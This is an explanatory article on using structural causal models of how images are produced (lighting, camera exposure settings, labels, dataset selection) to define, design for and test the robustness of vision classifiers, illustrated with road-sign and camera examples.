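# Using causal models of image generation to define, design for and test the robustness of vision models

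## How an image comes about, as a causal model

A causal model of image generation describes how a picture gets its pixel values. It lists the factors that affect the picture, such as the objects in the scene, the light, the camera's settings and file compression, and states what affects each of those factors. Computer vision researchers use these models to decide which changes a vision model should withstand, to plan which pictures to collect, and to trace test errors back to the conditions that caused them. The method comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing something as well as correlations.

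Poor light illustrates why a causal model might be worth the extra work. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, on a screen in a blacked-out room. They photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many combinations of camera settings. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had named 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. On the new photographs, with the camera on automatic exposure, it named 34.4% correctly with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. Photographing the screen therefore lowered accuracy by about 52 points even with the lamps on, and switching them off lowered it by only another 4.4, though the screen's own light kept the room from being fully dark. The camera settings mattered far more than the lamps. With the lamps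 off, accuracy on the same pictures ranged from 6.2% with the worst manual settings to 78.5% with the best.

A camera can compensate for dim light in several ways, each with a side effect. A longer exposure lets in more light but blurs whatever moves. A wider aperture, the opening in the lens, leaves less of the scene in focus. A higher ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, brightens the picture but adds noise. Shortening the exposure and raising the ISO to compensate therefore reduces blur but increases noise. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, point out that there is often no ideal compromise, so blur, noise and shallow focus occur together in one photograph.

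The usual robustness test, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of distortion one at a time, each at five strengths. It doesn't explain why some distortions occur together, and it may be a poor guide to which ones matter where the model will be used. In simulations by Drenkow and colleagues, a first step of impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values) reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only distortion. The same step reduced accuracy by 7.0 and 12.4 points in two simulated settings where four other distortions could also be present. Presumably the drops were smaller because the other distortions had already lowered accuracy. Still, a ranking based on the 29.1-point drop would be a ranking for conditions in which distortions occur one at a time.

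### Variables, mechanisms and noise

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each:

$$V = f_V(\mathrm{pa}(V),\, U_V)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(V)$ is the set of parents of $V$, its direct causes in the model. The function $f_V$ is the mechanism that produces $V$ from its parents, and the noise term $U_V$ covers every other influence on $V$. The model's causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each parent to its effect. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point.

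Take a camera with a fixed aperture and a fixed exposure time, which adapts to the light only by changing its ISO. (The full graph of camera settings belongs to the section on drawing the graph.) Write $L$ for the light on the scene, $I$ for the ISO and $X$ for the image:

$$L = U_L, \qquad I = f_I(L, U_I), \qquad X = f_X(L, I, U_X)$$

The graph has three arrows. $L \to I$ is there because automatic exposure raises the ISO in low light, and $L \to X$ and $I \to X$ are there because light and ISO both affect the pixels. $U_I$ includes any decision by the photographer to override the automatic setting, and $U_X$ includes whatever was in front of the lens.

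The equals signs work as they do in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives the example of pushing a book across a desk, where a harder push changes where the book ends up but moving the book does not change the push. Probabilities alone cannot express this direction, since Bayes' rule turns $P(L)P(I \mid L)$ into $P(I)P(L \mid I)$ without changing the joint distribution. Records of light and ISO therefore fit either arrow equally well, and the direction has to come from knowing how cameras work.

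If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

$$P(L, I, X) = P(L)\,P(I \mid L)\,P(X \mid L, I)$$

With more variables, the joint distribution is still the product of $P(V \mid \mathrm{pa}(V))$ over all of them. Factoring it this way helps when something changes. If the manufacturer ships new exposure software, $P(I \mid L)$ changes, but $P(L)$, which depends on the sun and the street lamps, and $P(X \mid L, I)$, which depends on optics and electronics, stay the same. If the factorization started with $P(I)P(L \mid I)$ instead, the same update would generally change both of those terms.

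Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, generalize this into a principle of independent mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism does not change the others. In their example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both countries. The principle is an assumption, usually a reasonable one for cameras, but a manufacturer can still change the lens and the software in the same release.

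The model also assumes that the noise terms are independent, which is easier to violate. If the camera could also vary its aperture but the model left this out, the photographer's choice of shooting mode might affect $I$ and $X$ by a route missing from the graph. $U_I$ and $U_X$ would then be correlated. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* describes correlated noise as a way to represent unmeasured common causes.

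### Seeing a high ISO and setting one

Photographs with a high ISO are mostly of dark scenes, but setting the ISO high by hand doesn't change the light in the scene. Causal inference distinguishes observing a high ISO from setting one, and the difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all scenes are bright and half dim, and that automatic exposure picks a high ISO for 90% of dim scenes and 10% of bright ones. Then 90% of the photographs with a high ISO show dim scenes. If the photographer instead set a high ISO for every scene, only half would.

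| | Low ISO | High ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Bright scene | 45% of photographs; classifier right on 90% | 5% of photographs; right on 80% |
| Dim scene | 5% of photographs; right on 50% | 45% of photographs; right on 60% |

An analyst who sorts these photographs by ISO finds 86% accuracy at low ISO and 62% at high ISO, and may conclude that high ISO lowers accuracy by 24 points. But if someone locks the camera at high ISO and photographs the same mix of scenes, half bright and half dim, accuracy is 70%. It is also 70% with the camera locked at low ISO. The ISO setting has no average effect in this example because high ISO raises accuracy by 10 points in dim scenes, where the picture would otherwise be too dark, and lowers it by 10 points in bright scenes, where it washes the picture out.

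Causal inference writes the locked camera as an intervention, $do(I=i)$: set the variable to a value regardless of its usual causes and let the effects follow. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from $L$ to $I$. In the formulas, a single term differs:

$$P(L, X \mid I=i) = P(L \mid I=i)\,P(X \mid L, I=i)$$

$$P(L, X \mid do(I=i)) = P(L)\,P(X \mid L, I=i)$$

Conditioning on high ISO raises the share of dim scenes from 50% to 90%, whereas intervening to set ISO high leaves it at 50%. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that an intervention assigns each chosen variable its value with probability one and leaves every other variable's factor in the joint distribution unchanged.

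A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism or distribution without fixing the variable at one value. Capping the ISO at 3200 is a soft intervention on $I$. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) propose one for road-sign classifiers that makes rare weather common, leaves the signs as they are, and measures performance on all of them. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) treats an adversarial attack, a deliberate manipulation of the pixels, as an intervention on the image itself that leaves everything upstream unchanged.

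A counterfactual concerns one particular photograph: what would this same scene have looked like with a different ISO? Answering it means keeping the noise terms at the values they had when the picture was taken. Let $X$ stand just for the brightness of the picture, and measure everything in stops (factors of two) from some normal level. A simple camera could then follow

$$I = -L + U_I, \qquad X = L + I + U_X$$

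For a photograph with $L=-3$, $I=3$ and $X=0.5$, the equations give $U_I=0$ and $U_X=0.5$. If the ISO had been 0, the brightness would have been $-3+0+0.5=-2.5$, and the picture would have been very dark. This counterfactual gives a single brightness for this scene, whereas the intervention $do(I=0)$ by itself gives a distribution of brightnesses across all scenes.

Schölkopf and colleagues explain that a causal graph with its conditional probabilities is enough to work out the effects of interventions, but counterfactuals also need the functions and the noise, because many combinations of function and noise produce the same probabilities. Nobody can find the noise for a real image by subtraction, so *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a generative model whose latent variables serve as the noise. The section on counterfactual test images covers this technique.

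### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. The online textbook chapter *Computer Vision* has an ImageNet picture of a Staffordshire bull terrier puppy with a breeder's web address in the corner. If many training pictures of the breed came from that breeder, a classifier could learn the watermark instead of the dog. The confounder is the source of the picture, which determines both the breed and the watermark. The chapter uses the word more loosely, for any misleading element that tends to appear with the subject, such as the hands holding the puppy. The strict sense is more useful here because it identifies where the association comes from.

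A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. ISO is a mediator between light and image. In the equations above, switching on a lamp that adds three stops of light brightens the picture by three stops directly, but the camera then lowers the ISO by three stops, so the total effect is zero. An analyst who compares only photographs with equal ISO will find the direct effect of three stops. Both figures are correct, but the total effect is what a user will see when the lamp goes on, while the direct effect reflects the optics.

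A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it can create a correlation between them. Say a picture editor keeps a wildlife photograph if it is well lit or if it shows a rare animal. Of all the photographs taken, a tenth show the rare animal, whatever the light. Of those kept, a tenth of the well-lit ones show it, and so do all of the dim ones. A classifier trained on this collection can learn to treat darkness as a sign of the rare animal, though the two are unrelated among all the photographs taken.

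These cases behave differently when an analyst accounts for the middle variable, and the factorisation shows why. Write $S$ for the source of the dog picture, $D$ for the breed and $W$ for the watermark, with arrows $S \to D$ and $S \to W$. Dividing the joint distribution by $P(S)$ gives

$$P(D, W \mid S) = \frac{P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(W \mid S)}{P(S)} = P(D \mid S)\,P(W \mid S)$$

so within a single source, breed and watermark are independent. For the editor, write $R$ for the rare animal and $K$ for the decision to keep the picture, with arrows $L \to K$ and $R \to K$. The joint distribution is $P(L)P(R)P(K \mid L, R)$. Summing over $K$ leaves $P(L)P(R)$, so light and animal start out independent. Fixing $K$ at "kept" leaves in place a factor that contains both $L$ and $R$, and this ties them together.

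D-separation extends the reasoning to graphs of any size. Let $Z$ be a set of variables whose values are known. A path between two other variables can follow arrows in either direction. It is blocked if it passes through a member of $Z$ that is not a collider on that path, or through a collider when neither the collider nor any of its effects is in $Z$. If every path between the two variables is blocked, they are independent given $Z$. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* reviews the criterion and credits the proof to Verma and Pearl.

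In the camera graph, two paths connect ISO ($I$) and the image ($X$): $I \to X$ and $I \leftarrow L \to X$. Conditioning on the light ($L$) blocks the second path and leaves the causal one open. Intervening on ISO also leaves only the causal path, because it removes the arrow from $L$ to $I$. This is why we can sometimes learn the effect of an intervention from ordinary photographs, using a formula given in a later section.

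An open path allows an association but doesn't guarantee one. In the equations with stops, $X$ works out to $U_I + U_X$, so brightness is independent of light even though light affects it. Automatic exposure is designed to produce this cancellation, and a researcher inferring the arrows from such data could easily leave one out. Missing arrows make a causal graph testable because they imply independences among its variables. The three-arrow graph implies none, so observations of those three variables alone could never refute it.

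### Where the approach comes from

Social scientists had long used systems of mostly linear structural equations. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, presented graphs as a mathematical language for combining subject knowledge with data without assuming any particular form of equation. The diagram shows whether the assumptions are enough to obtain a causal effect from non-experimental data and, if they are, gives the formula. In a later commentary, Pearl argued that scientists had lacked a way to write down the direction of causation because the equals sign in algebra is symmetric.

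In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) brought into machine learning the question of whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In their example, someone intends to write a 7, the intention produces a hand movement, and the movement produces the image. The label therefore causes the input, and the classifier predicts the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. The mechanism that should stay stable is $P(X \mid Y)$, the way people write each digit $Y$, while the $P(Y \mid X)$ that a classifier estimates shifts with the frequency of the digits. Suppose 1 and 7 are the only digits, and a person writing either one is equally likely to produce a particular stroke. The probability that the stroke is a 7 is then 0.5 if the two digits are equally common and 0.8 if 7s are four times as common.

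They also predicted that extra unlabelled inputs may help when the label causes the input, but not when the input causes the label, because then the distribution of inputs carries no information about how the input produces the label. They supported this by re-analysing results from three other studies and ran no new experiments. Schölkopf recalled in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that the group had noticed how often classifiers were solving anticausal problems.

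The direction of the arrow between image and label is less clear for photographs than for digits. Most vision datasets get their labels from people who look at finished pictures, so the 2021 review by Drenkow and colleagues draws an arrow from the image to the label. But a dog in front of the camera also causes the image, so $Y$ is a cause of the pixels if it means the dog's actual breed and an effect of them if it means the annotator's answer. In the second case, making the photograph too dark for the annotator to read can change the label as well as the prediction.

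## Drawing the causal graph for a vision task

A dog's actual breed and an annotator's answer are different variables, so whoever draws a causal graph first has to decide which one the vision model should predict. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Write the task as a question about an image, and define the correct answer.
2. List the causes of the image: the objects that the question is about, other objects that might distract from them, the environment, the sensor, and the processing after capture.
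3. Draw an arrow between two variables only for a physical or procedural reason, and write the reason down.
4. Add the source of the label, such as an annotator, a laboratory test or a caption.
5. Add a variable for whether an image entered the dataset, with an arrow from everything that influenced the decision.
6. Mark every variable that nobody recorded.

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, and drew a causal graph for each in *The Causal Chambers*. An arrow from A to B means that intervening on A changes the distribution of later measurements of B, and they give a physical reason for each arrow. Some arrows would be hard to guess. For instance, the wind tunnel's two fans share a power supply, so the load on one fan slightly changes the current the other draws.

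Somebody who didn't know about the power supply would probably have left that arrow out. In most causal graphs this would be an error, because a missing arrow means that there is no direct effect. Gamella and colleagues use a weaker reading, in which a missing arrow only means that nobody has established an effect. This fairly describes what they know, but the formulas for estimating effects require the stronger reading, so it is worth writing down a reason for each missing arrow too.

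Selection and unrecorded variables are easy to forget because neither appears in the data. Suppose engineers collect pictures of road signs from cameras in cars and delete the blurred frames. The graph then has an arrow from the image to the decision to keep it, and the dataset contains only the frames that were kept. If nobody noted the type of road, it is an unrecorded confounder, because motorways have different signs from side streets and cars go faster on them, which blurs the pictures. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder et al., 2019) draws a dashed line between two objects, such as cars and bicycles, when something outside the graph may make them appear together.

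### A general graph for images

The 2021 review by Drenkow and colleagues contains a graph general enough to be a starting point for most imaging tasks. The table below applies this graph to a road-sign classifier. Its last column lists each node's parents according to the review's equations, and the example values are illustrations.

| Node | What it covers | Example value | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
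| Task, $T$ | The question about the image | "Which sign is this?" | None |
| Appearance nuisances, $E_A$ | Weather, lighting, atmosphere | Snow at dusk | $T$ |
| Distractors, $E_D$ | Objects that hide or compete with the target | A branch across the sign | $T, E_A$ |
| Concepts, $C$ | The objects of interest | A stop sign | $T, E_A$ |
| Sensor, $S$ | Capture, including noise, lens and camera position | A tilted camera behind a windscreen | $C, E_D$ |
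| Renderer, $R$ | Changes after capture | Heavy JPEG compression | $S$ |
| Image, $X$ | The final pixels | The compressed picture | $R$ |
| Label, $Y$ | The answer to the question | "Stop" | $T, X$ |

The arrow from task to weather means that the task affects where people take pictures, and so what weather appears in them. The task also determines what counts as a concept. If the task were about trees, the branch would be the concept and the stop sign a distractor. An arrow from weather to concepts makes sense if, for example, the road authority puts up ice warnings in winter.

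The equations include no direct effect of appearance nuisances on the sensor. They therefore imply that the weather cannot affect the picture once the sign and the distractors are fixed, but fog between the sign and the lens does affect it. Letting $C$ stand for the sign as it looks in the fog would fix the equations, but then nobody could change the weather while keeping $C$ the same. Adding the arrow $E_A \to S$ to the graph seems better. The review offers the graph as a conceptual framework, so users should expect to modify it.

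### The exposure triangle

For many tasks a single sensor node is too coarse. In their later paper on robustness audits, Drenkow and colleagues split it into exposure time, aperture and ISO, known together as the "exposure triangle". Write $L$ for light, $E$ for exposure time, $F$ for aperture, $I$ for ISO and $X$ for the image. The graph of an automatic camera that chooses its exposure time first, its aperture second and its ISO last has these arrows:

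| Arrow | Reason | Also present if the settings ignore the light? |
|---|---|---|
| $L \to X$ | A brighter scene sends more light to the sensor | Yes |
| $E \to X$ | A longer exposure brightens the picture and blurs motion | Yes |
| $F \to X$ | A wider opening brightens the picture and leaves less of it in focus | Yes |
| $I \to X$ | A higher ISO brightens the picture and adds noise | Yes |
| $L \to E,\; L \to F,\; L \to I$ | The camera measures the light and adjusts its settings | No |
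| $E \to F,\; E \to I,\; F \to I$ | Each later setting makes up what the earlier ones left over | No |

The arrows between the settings are there because the camera has one target, normal brightness, and three ways to reach it. In stops from a normal level, the target is $L+E+F+I=0$. Suppose that the camera can lengthen the exposure by up to three stops and open the aperture by up to two, and covers the rest with ISO. In dim light, where $L$ is negative, it follows

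$$E=\min(-L,\,3), \qquad F=\min(-L-E,\,2), \qquad I=-L-E-F$$

When the scene is two stops too dark, only the exposure time changes. When it is seven stops too dark, the camera sets $E=3$, $F=2$ and $I=2$, so blur, shallow focus and noise can all appear together. Suppose the camera then detects movement and limits the exposure time to one extra stop. The light is still $-7$ and the aperture still opens by two stops, so the ISO has to rise by four stops instead of two. The arrow $E \to I$ represents this effect.

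The order of the choices depends on the camera's mode. In aperture-priority mode, the photographer chooses the aperture and the camera then calculates the exposure time, so the arrow runs from $F$ to $E$. If a dataset includes images taken in different modes, their causal graphs differ, and it is simplest to draw one for each mode.

For their tests with rendered scenes, Drenkow and colleagues used a version with arrows from lighting to exposure and F-stop, from exposure to F-stop, and from both settings to noise. The number of render cycles, which controls how grainy the picture is, stood in for ISO. They drew the strength of each arrow at random between −1 and 1, so the strengths do not describe any real camera. This version has no arrow from lighting to noise, so light affects noise only through exposure and F-stop. The camera in the example above would violate this assumption, because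 once its exposure time and aperture reach their limits, only the ISO still responds to the light.

The arrows into the camera settings disappear only if someone chooses the settings without regard to the light. Baek and colleagues did this in the validation half of their dataset, ImageNet-ES. They photographed each of 1,000 displayed pictures at all 64 combinations of four ISO values, four shutter speeds and four apertures, with the lamps on and off, for a total of 128,000 images, so light and settings are unrelated by design. A photographer with a manual camera usually checks the light meter before choosing settings, which restores the arrows. In automatic mode, the researchers took five shots of each picture under each lighting condition because the camera could choose different settings each time. In a causal model, that variation belongs to the noise terms.

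Automatic exposure can also create a loop, because a video camera measures the brightness of one frame to set the exposure for the next. The wind tunnel built by Gamella and colleagues has a similar loop in one configuration. The fans affect the air pressure, and a controller adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant, which adds arrows from pressure back to the fans. Causal graphs of the kind used here don't allow loops, so the usual solution is to give each moment its own variables, with arrows $X_{t-1} \to I_t \to X_t$. A flash similarly calls for two separate light variables, because the light already in the room influences whether the flash fires, and the flash then changes the light on the scene.

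### Does the label cause the image?

The direction of the arrow between the label $Y$ and the image $X$ affects later conclusions more than any other choice in the graph. If $Y$ is the patient's actual condition, then $Y \to X$, because a tumour changes how a scan looks but editing the scan does not change the tumour. If $Y$ is what a radiologist wrote after looking at the scan, then $X \to Y$. If $Y$ is a biopsy result, neither causes the other, because the tumour causes both the scan's appearance and the biopsy result.

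Researchers have drawn object classification in more than one of these ways. Goyal and colleagues treat the objects as causes of the picture, along with the background, lighting, angle and camera, because a mechanism leads from all of these to the pixels. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, also draw $Y \to X$, and give the image three causes: the class $Y$, manipulable factors $M$, such as rotation, and other causes $Z$, such as handwriting style. This makes robustness easy to define, since a valid perturbation changes $M$ but not $Y$. Drenkow and colleagues draw $X \to Y$ in both papers, which suits labels from annotators. Their review makes the task a second parent of $Y$, so one picture can have different correct answers for different tasks.

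The third reading, with a common cause, fits a photographer who writes a caption from memory of the scene. It would also fit many robustness tests that start from labelled photographs. In the audit experiments, Drenkow and colleagues corrupted ImageNet pictures and kept the original labels. The corruption could not affect those labels, because annotators had seen the pictures before they were corrupted. The original picture is therefore a common cause of the label and the corrupted image, even though the paper's graph has an arrow from the image to the label.

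Suppose annotators and a classifier both correctly name the huskies in 100 photographs taken in good light, but in dim light both mistake the same 20 huskies for wolves. Accuracy measured against the annotators' labels for the dim pictures stays at 100%, so dim light appears to have no effect, even though accuracy measured against the dogs' actual breed falls to 80%. The first figure measures only whether the classifier agrees with people who see the same picture. It is safest to include both breed and annotation in the graph, with arrows from breed to image and from image to annotation, and to state which of the two the test uses.

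In the handwritten digits example from the previous section, the label causes the image, so a new mix of classes changes $P(Y \mid X)$. If annotators instead produce the label from the image, $P(Y \mid X)$ describes how they label images, and a new mix of images does not change it as long as the annotators and their instructions stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues add two variants in which the class and the manipulable factors are related. In the first, the class causes a factor, as when patients too ill to stand are more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. In the second, the class and the factor share a cause, as when one hospital has both sicker patients and older scanners. Testers who set the factor themselves remove the arrows into it, so both variants reduce to the simpler graph for their test images. The training images still come from the graph with those arrows,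 so a model can learn to treat the portable machine as a sign of disease.

### Checking the graph against data

The missing arrows in a graph imply independences that an analyst can check in the records. For example, if a graph of street photography has the arrows hour → light → ISO and no other path from hour to ISO, the hour should carry no information about the ISO among photographs taken in equal light. If evening pictures have a higher ISO than afternoon ones taken in the same light, the graph lacks an arrow or a variable. Perhaps people switch to night mode after sunset.

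Many cameras store the time, exposure time, aperture and ISO in the picture file as EXIF tags, so most of the data for this check may already exist. The light needs a separate measurement, for example from a light meter. Calculating it from the settings, assuming the camera exposed the picture correctly, would make the test circular. For a camera that varies only its ISO, the calculated light is the ISO with its sign reversed, so the graph would pass even if it were wrong. If the sample is small, passing is weak evidence even with measured light, because the test can miss a real dependence.

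Some rival graphs fit any such records equally well. Suppose the data show that light and ISO are independent given exposure time. Three chains imply this, and they are three ways of writing the same joint distribution:

$$P(L)P(E \mid L)P(I \mid E) = P(E)P(L \mid E)P(I \mid E) = P(I)P(E \mid I)P(L \mid E)$$

Let $L$ be light, $E$ exposure time and $I$ ISO. The graphs $L \to E \to I$, $L \leftarrow E \to I$ and $L \leftarrow E \leftarrow I$ all imply that light and ISO are independent given exposure time, so we cannot distinguish them by collecting more photographs. The collider $L \to E \leftarrow I$ is different because it implies that light and ISO are independent when we do not condition on exposure time. In general, two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between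 them.

Changing the exposure time doesn't change the daylight, so the arrow in the example can't run from exposure time to daylight. Where physics doesn't settle the direction, an experiment may. Gamella and colleagues checked their graphs with randomized experiments, and someone with access to the camera can lock one setting and see which others change. For the arrow between image and label, the practical approach is to find out where the dataset's labels came from, because $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$ imply no independence that could distinguish them.

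People who know the camera or the clinic can review the graph as well, and their time is probably best spent on the missing arrows. Drenkow and colleagues recommend treating the graph as a hypothesis that experts refine through further experiments. They also suggest repeating the analysis with several rival graphs, which is cheap compared with running the vision model again. (How much a wrong arrow distorts the estimates belongs to the section on measuring the effects of imaging conditions.)

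Researchers disagree about how complete a graph can be. Drenkow and colleagues argue that computer vision has an advantage over fields such as medicine and economics, because experts know the sensor and the physics of imaging well. Goyal and colleagues write that nobody has a good understanding of the complete graph behind natural images, and that in most cases one cannot hope to account for every confounder between an object and an image. Both seem right about different parts of the graph, since engineers can document a camera they designed, but the reasons bicycles appear near cars were not designed and are harder to document.

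Public image datasets rarely allow even the simple checks. Drenkow and colleagues report that dataset publishers typically remove EXIF tags, for reasons such as privacy and storage, and often exclude pictures taken in difficult conditions. They had to test their own method on simulated data because no public benchmark had enough capture metadata. The camera settings in ImageNet-ES are known, but researchers assigned every combination used in its manual shots, so these shots can show how settings affect an image but not how photographers choose them.

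### Learning the graph from images

An algorithm might learn a graph that people find hard to draw, but this is difficult even when the variables come as a table of measurements. On data from the light tunnel, Gamella and colleagues found that two algorithms recovered the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors but struggled with weak and nonlinear effects. A third algorithm, for time series, did about as well as random guessing on data from the wind tunnel, even though the data matched the setting it was designed for.

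Causal representation learning attempts something harder, which is to find the variables themselves in the pixels, and in some versions the arrows too. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three such methods on the light tunnel. The tunnel has five inputs: the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarizing filters. The researchers generated the inputs from a graph of their own choosing, so they knew the right answer. One usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each of the $D$ true variables $Z_i$ with a different learned variable $\hat Z_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the best pairing $\pi$:

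$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left|\mathrm{corr}\!\left(Z_i, \hat Z_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

A method that uses contrastive learning scored 0.285 out of a possible 1 when given 60,000 real images, including 10,000 for an intervention on each input. Its graphs differed from the true graph by an average of 7.6 arrows, although five variables form only ten pairs. The graphs also varied widely across five runs from different random starting points. On synthetic images from a noiseless simulator of the same tunnel, the method scored 0.891 and its graphs were off by two arrows.

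The real images contained the information needed to recover the inputs, since an ordinary supervised model could do it. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to noise in how the images are produced. This is discouraging for work on photographs, which always contain sensor noise and usually show far more complicated scenes. The other two methods didn't consistently recover the inputs either. One of them failed to separate the two filter angles even when its data included a sensor reading that tracked one angle almost perfectly.

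*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a much more varied benchmark built from simulations. It has about 200,000 images, plus videos, in 24 scenes that range from people in rooms to robots and traffic, and the researchers wrote each scene's graph by hand. On three scenes of simple physics, such as a cylinder compressing a spring, a model trained on the true variables averaged an MCC of 0.99. The four methods that had to find the variables unaided averaged between 0.26 and 0.58.

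A second measure, $R^2$, gives the share of the variation in the true variables that all the learned variables together can predict. The contrastive method averaged 0.97 on $R^2$ but only 0.43 on MCC. It captured nearly all the information but mixed the true variables together, so it had no separate variable for "spring stiffness" or "light angle" from which to draw an arrow.

These scores come from scenes that did not meet all the methods' assumptions. The best method, for instance, needs images from many different settings, but the benchmark supplied only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a version of the spring scene with enough settings, the method's MCC clearly improved. But someone with an ordinary photo collection cannot generate the missing settings, and may not know how many the method needs. CausalVerse also lacks natural variation between sensors, so it cannot be used to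 test whether a method would find the exposure triangle. For now, someone who knows the camera and the labelling process is a better source for the graph than the pixels.

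## Deciding which changes a model should withstand

With a causal graph in hand, engineers can go through its variables one at a time and decide what the model should do when each one changes. Three questions settle most cases:

1. If this variable changed, would the correct answer stay the same?
2. Can the variable change, or take rare values, where people will use the model?
3. Would the image still hold enough information to give the correct answer?

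If the answer to all three is yes, the model should withstand the change. If changing the variable also changes the correct output, the model's output must change too. If the change can't happen in use, engineers don't need to test for it until the use changes. And if the image no longer contains the information needed to determine the correct output, no model can meet the requirement, so the engineers have to prevent the condition or let the model abstain.

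This list draws on several papers, none of which sets out the questions in this order. Zhang and colleagues rule out manipulations of the class. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) call an attribute spurious if it affects the image but does not cause the label. The question about use comes from the 2021 review by Drenkow and colleagues, who define robustness by how probable an imaging condition is. The question about information comes from *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* by Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), who assume that some function of the pixels fully recovers the label's contribution to the image.

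The table applies the questions to a road-sign classifier for cars sold in Germany. The correct answer is the sign that stands by the road, even if an annotator might read the picture differently. The entries are plausible judgements that a real team would have to check.

| Variable and change | Same correct answer? | Possible in use? | Enough information left? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
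| Sign class: a stop sign instead of a give-way sign | No | Yes | Yes | Change the answer |
| Snow in the air and on the sign | Yes | Yes, in winter | Yes, until it covers the symbol | Withstand it up to that point |
| A branch in front of the sign | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it hides | Withstand partial cover; decline to answer if the symbol is hidden |
| A longer exposure time, which adds motion blur | Yes | Yes, at dusk | Yes, if the blur is short | Withstand short blur; limit the exposure time |
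| Stronger JPEG compression | Yes | Only if the system compresses frames first | Yes, except at extreme settings | Withstand the settings in use |
| Country: Japan or Britain instead of Germany | Not always | Only if the company sells cars there | Not always | Collect new data |

The column on information is the hardest to fill in, because it depends on which signs the model has to tell apart. Half an octagon is enough to recognise a stop sign, but the digits on a speed limit sign must be visible. If blur makes the signs for 30 and 80 km/h produce identical pictures, and the two are equally common, the best possible classifier will be right half the time. *RobustCLEVR* has the same difficulty with its rendered scenes, since severe corruption prevents any method from fully recovering the objects. Its scores can still rank methods, but nobody knows how high a perfect method would score. Engineers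 could confirm that the information is there by checking that people can read the sign in the degraded picture. If people can't read it, the information may still be there, because a model might use cues that people miss.

### Why a new country calls for new data

Suppose the company starts selling the cars in Japan, where the stop sign is a red triangle pointing down. In the graph, the design $D$ of a sign has two parents, its class $C$ and the country $K$. German photographs show how classes correspond to designs in Germany, $P(D \mid C, K=\text{Germany})$, but not in Japan, $P(D \mid C, K=\text{Japan})$. An engineer could require the model to answer "stop" to both the octagon and the triangle, but the model would need labelled pictures of Japanese signs to learn this, because no German picture connects the triangle with stopping. German give-way signs are also triangles pointing down,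 so a model trained only on German pictures might well answer "give way" to a Japanese stop sign.

A red ring around the number 50 means 50 km/h in Germany but 50 mph, or about 80 km/h, in Britain. If the model outputs a speed in km/h, identical pictures from the two countries have different correct answers, so a model that sees only the picture must be wrong in one country. Making the model invariant to the country would guarantee this error. More pictures won't help unless the model also receives the country as an input, for example from satellite navigation.

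Other things that vary between countries, such as the trees and buildings behind the sign, are ordinary nuisances, so it makes sense to replace "country" in the graph with the variables it affects and ask the three questions about each one. Drenkow and colleagues use a change of country as their main example of distribution shift because it alters the landscape, the signs, and the languages and symbols on them at once.

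### Corruption, shift and attack as places on the graph

People use "robustness" to mean several different things. The 2021 review found 53 studies of robustness to natural image changes and reported that few of them formally defined the term. Drenkow and colleagues proposed defining it by where on the causal graph something unusual happens, and *RobustCLEVR* later extended the scheme to four cases.

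A corruption is a rare value of the environment, the sensor or the processing, while every mechanism stays as it was. For snow, this means

$$P(E_A = \text{snow}) < \delta$$

where $E_A$ stands for the appearance nuisances and $\delta$ is some small threshold. Rare conditions need their own tests because they hardly affect average accuracy. If snow appears in 0.5% of images, a classifier that fails on every one of them can still score 99.5%. On the other hand, the usual summary scores for corruption tests give every type and strength equal weight, although some are far more common than others.

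A distribution shift is a change in one or more mechanisms. Kaur and colleagues distinguish shifts that bring new values of an attribute from shifts that change its correlation with the label. They tested both on small images of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, accuracy was 61.9% when the digits' rotation shifted, 30.9% when the correlation between colour and label shifted, and 25.2% when both happened. The last two are worse than random guessing. A model that withstands one of these shifts may fail when both happen together, so a list of requirements should include the combinations that are likely to occur in use.

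Values outside the support have zero probability under the assumed distribution, such as a sign design that did not exist when the engineers drew the graph. *RobustCLEVR* treats the occurrence of such values as an extreme case of distribution shift.

Direct manipulation is an intervention on the pixels, $do(X=x')$. A sticker on the sign changes the environment, which the camera then photographs. Researchers usually limit an attack by the size of the change to the pixels, but this limit is a poor guide to natural changes. Drenkow and colleagues point out that ordinary salt-and-pepper noise easily exceeds it.

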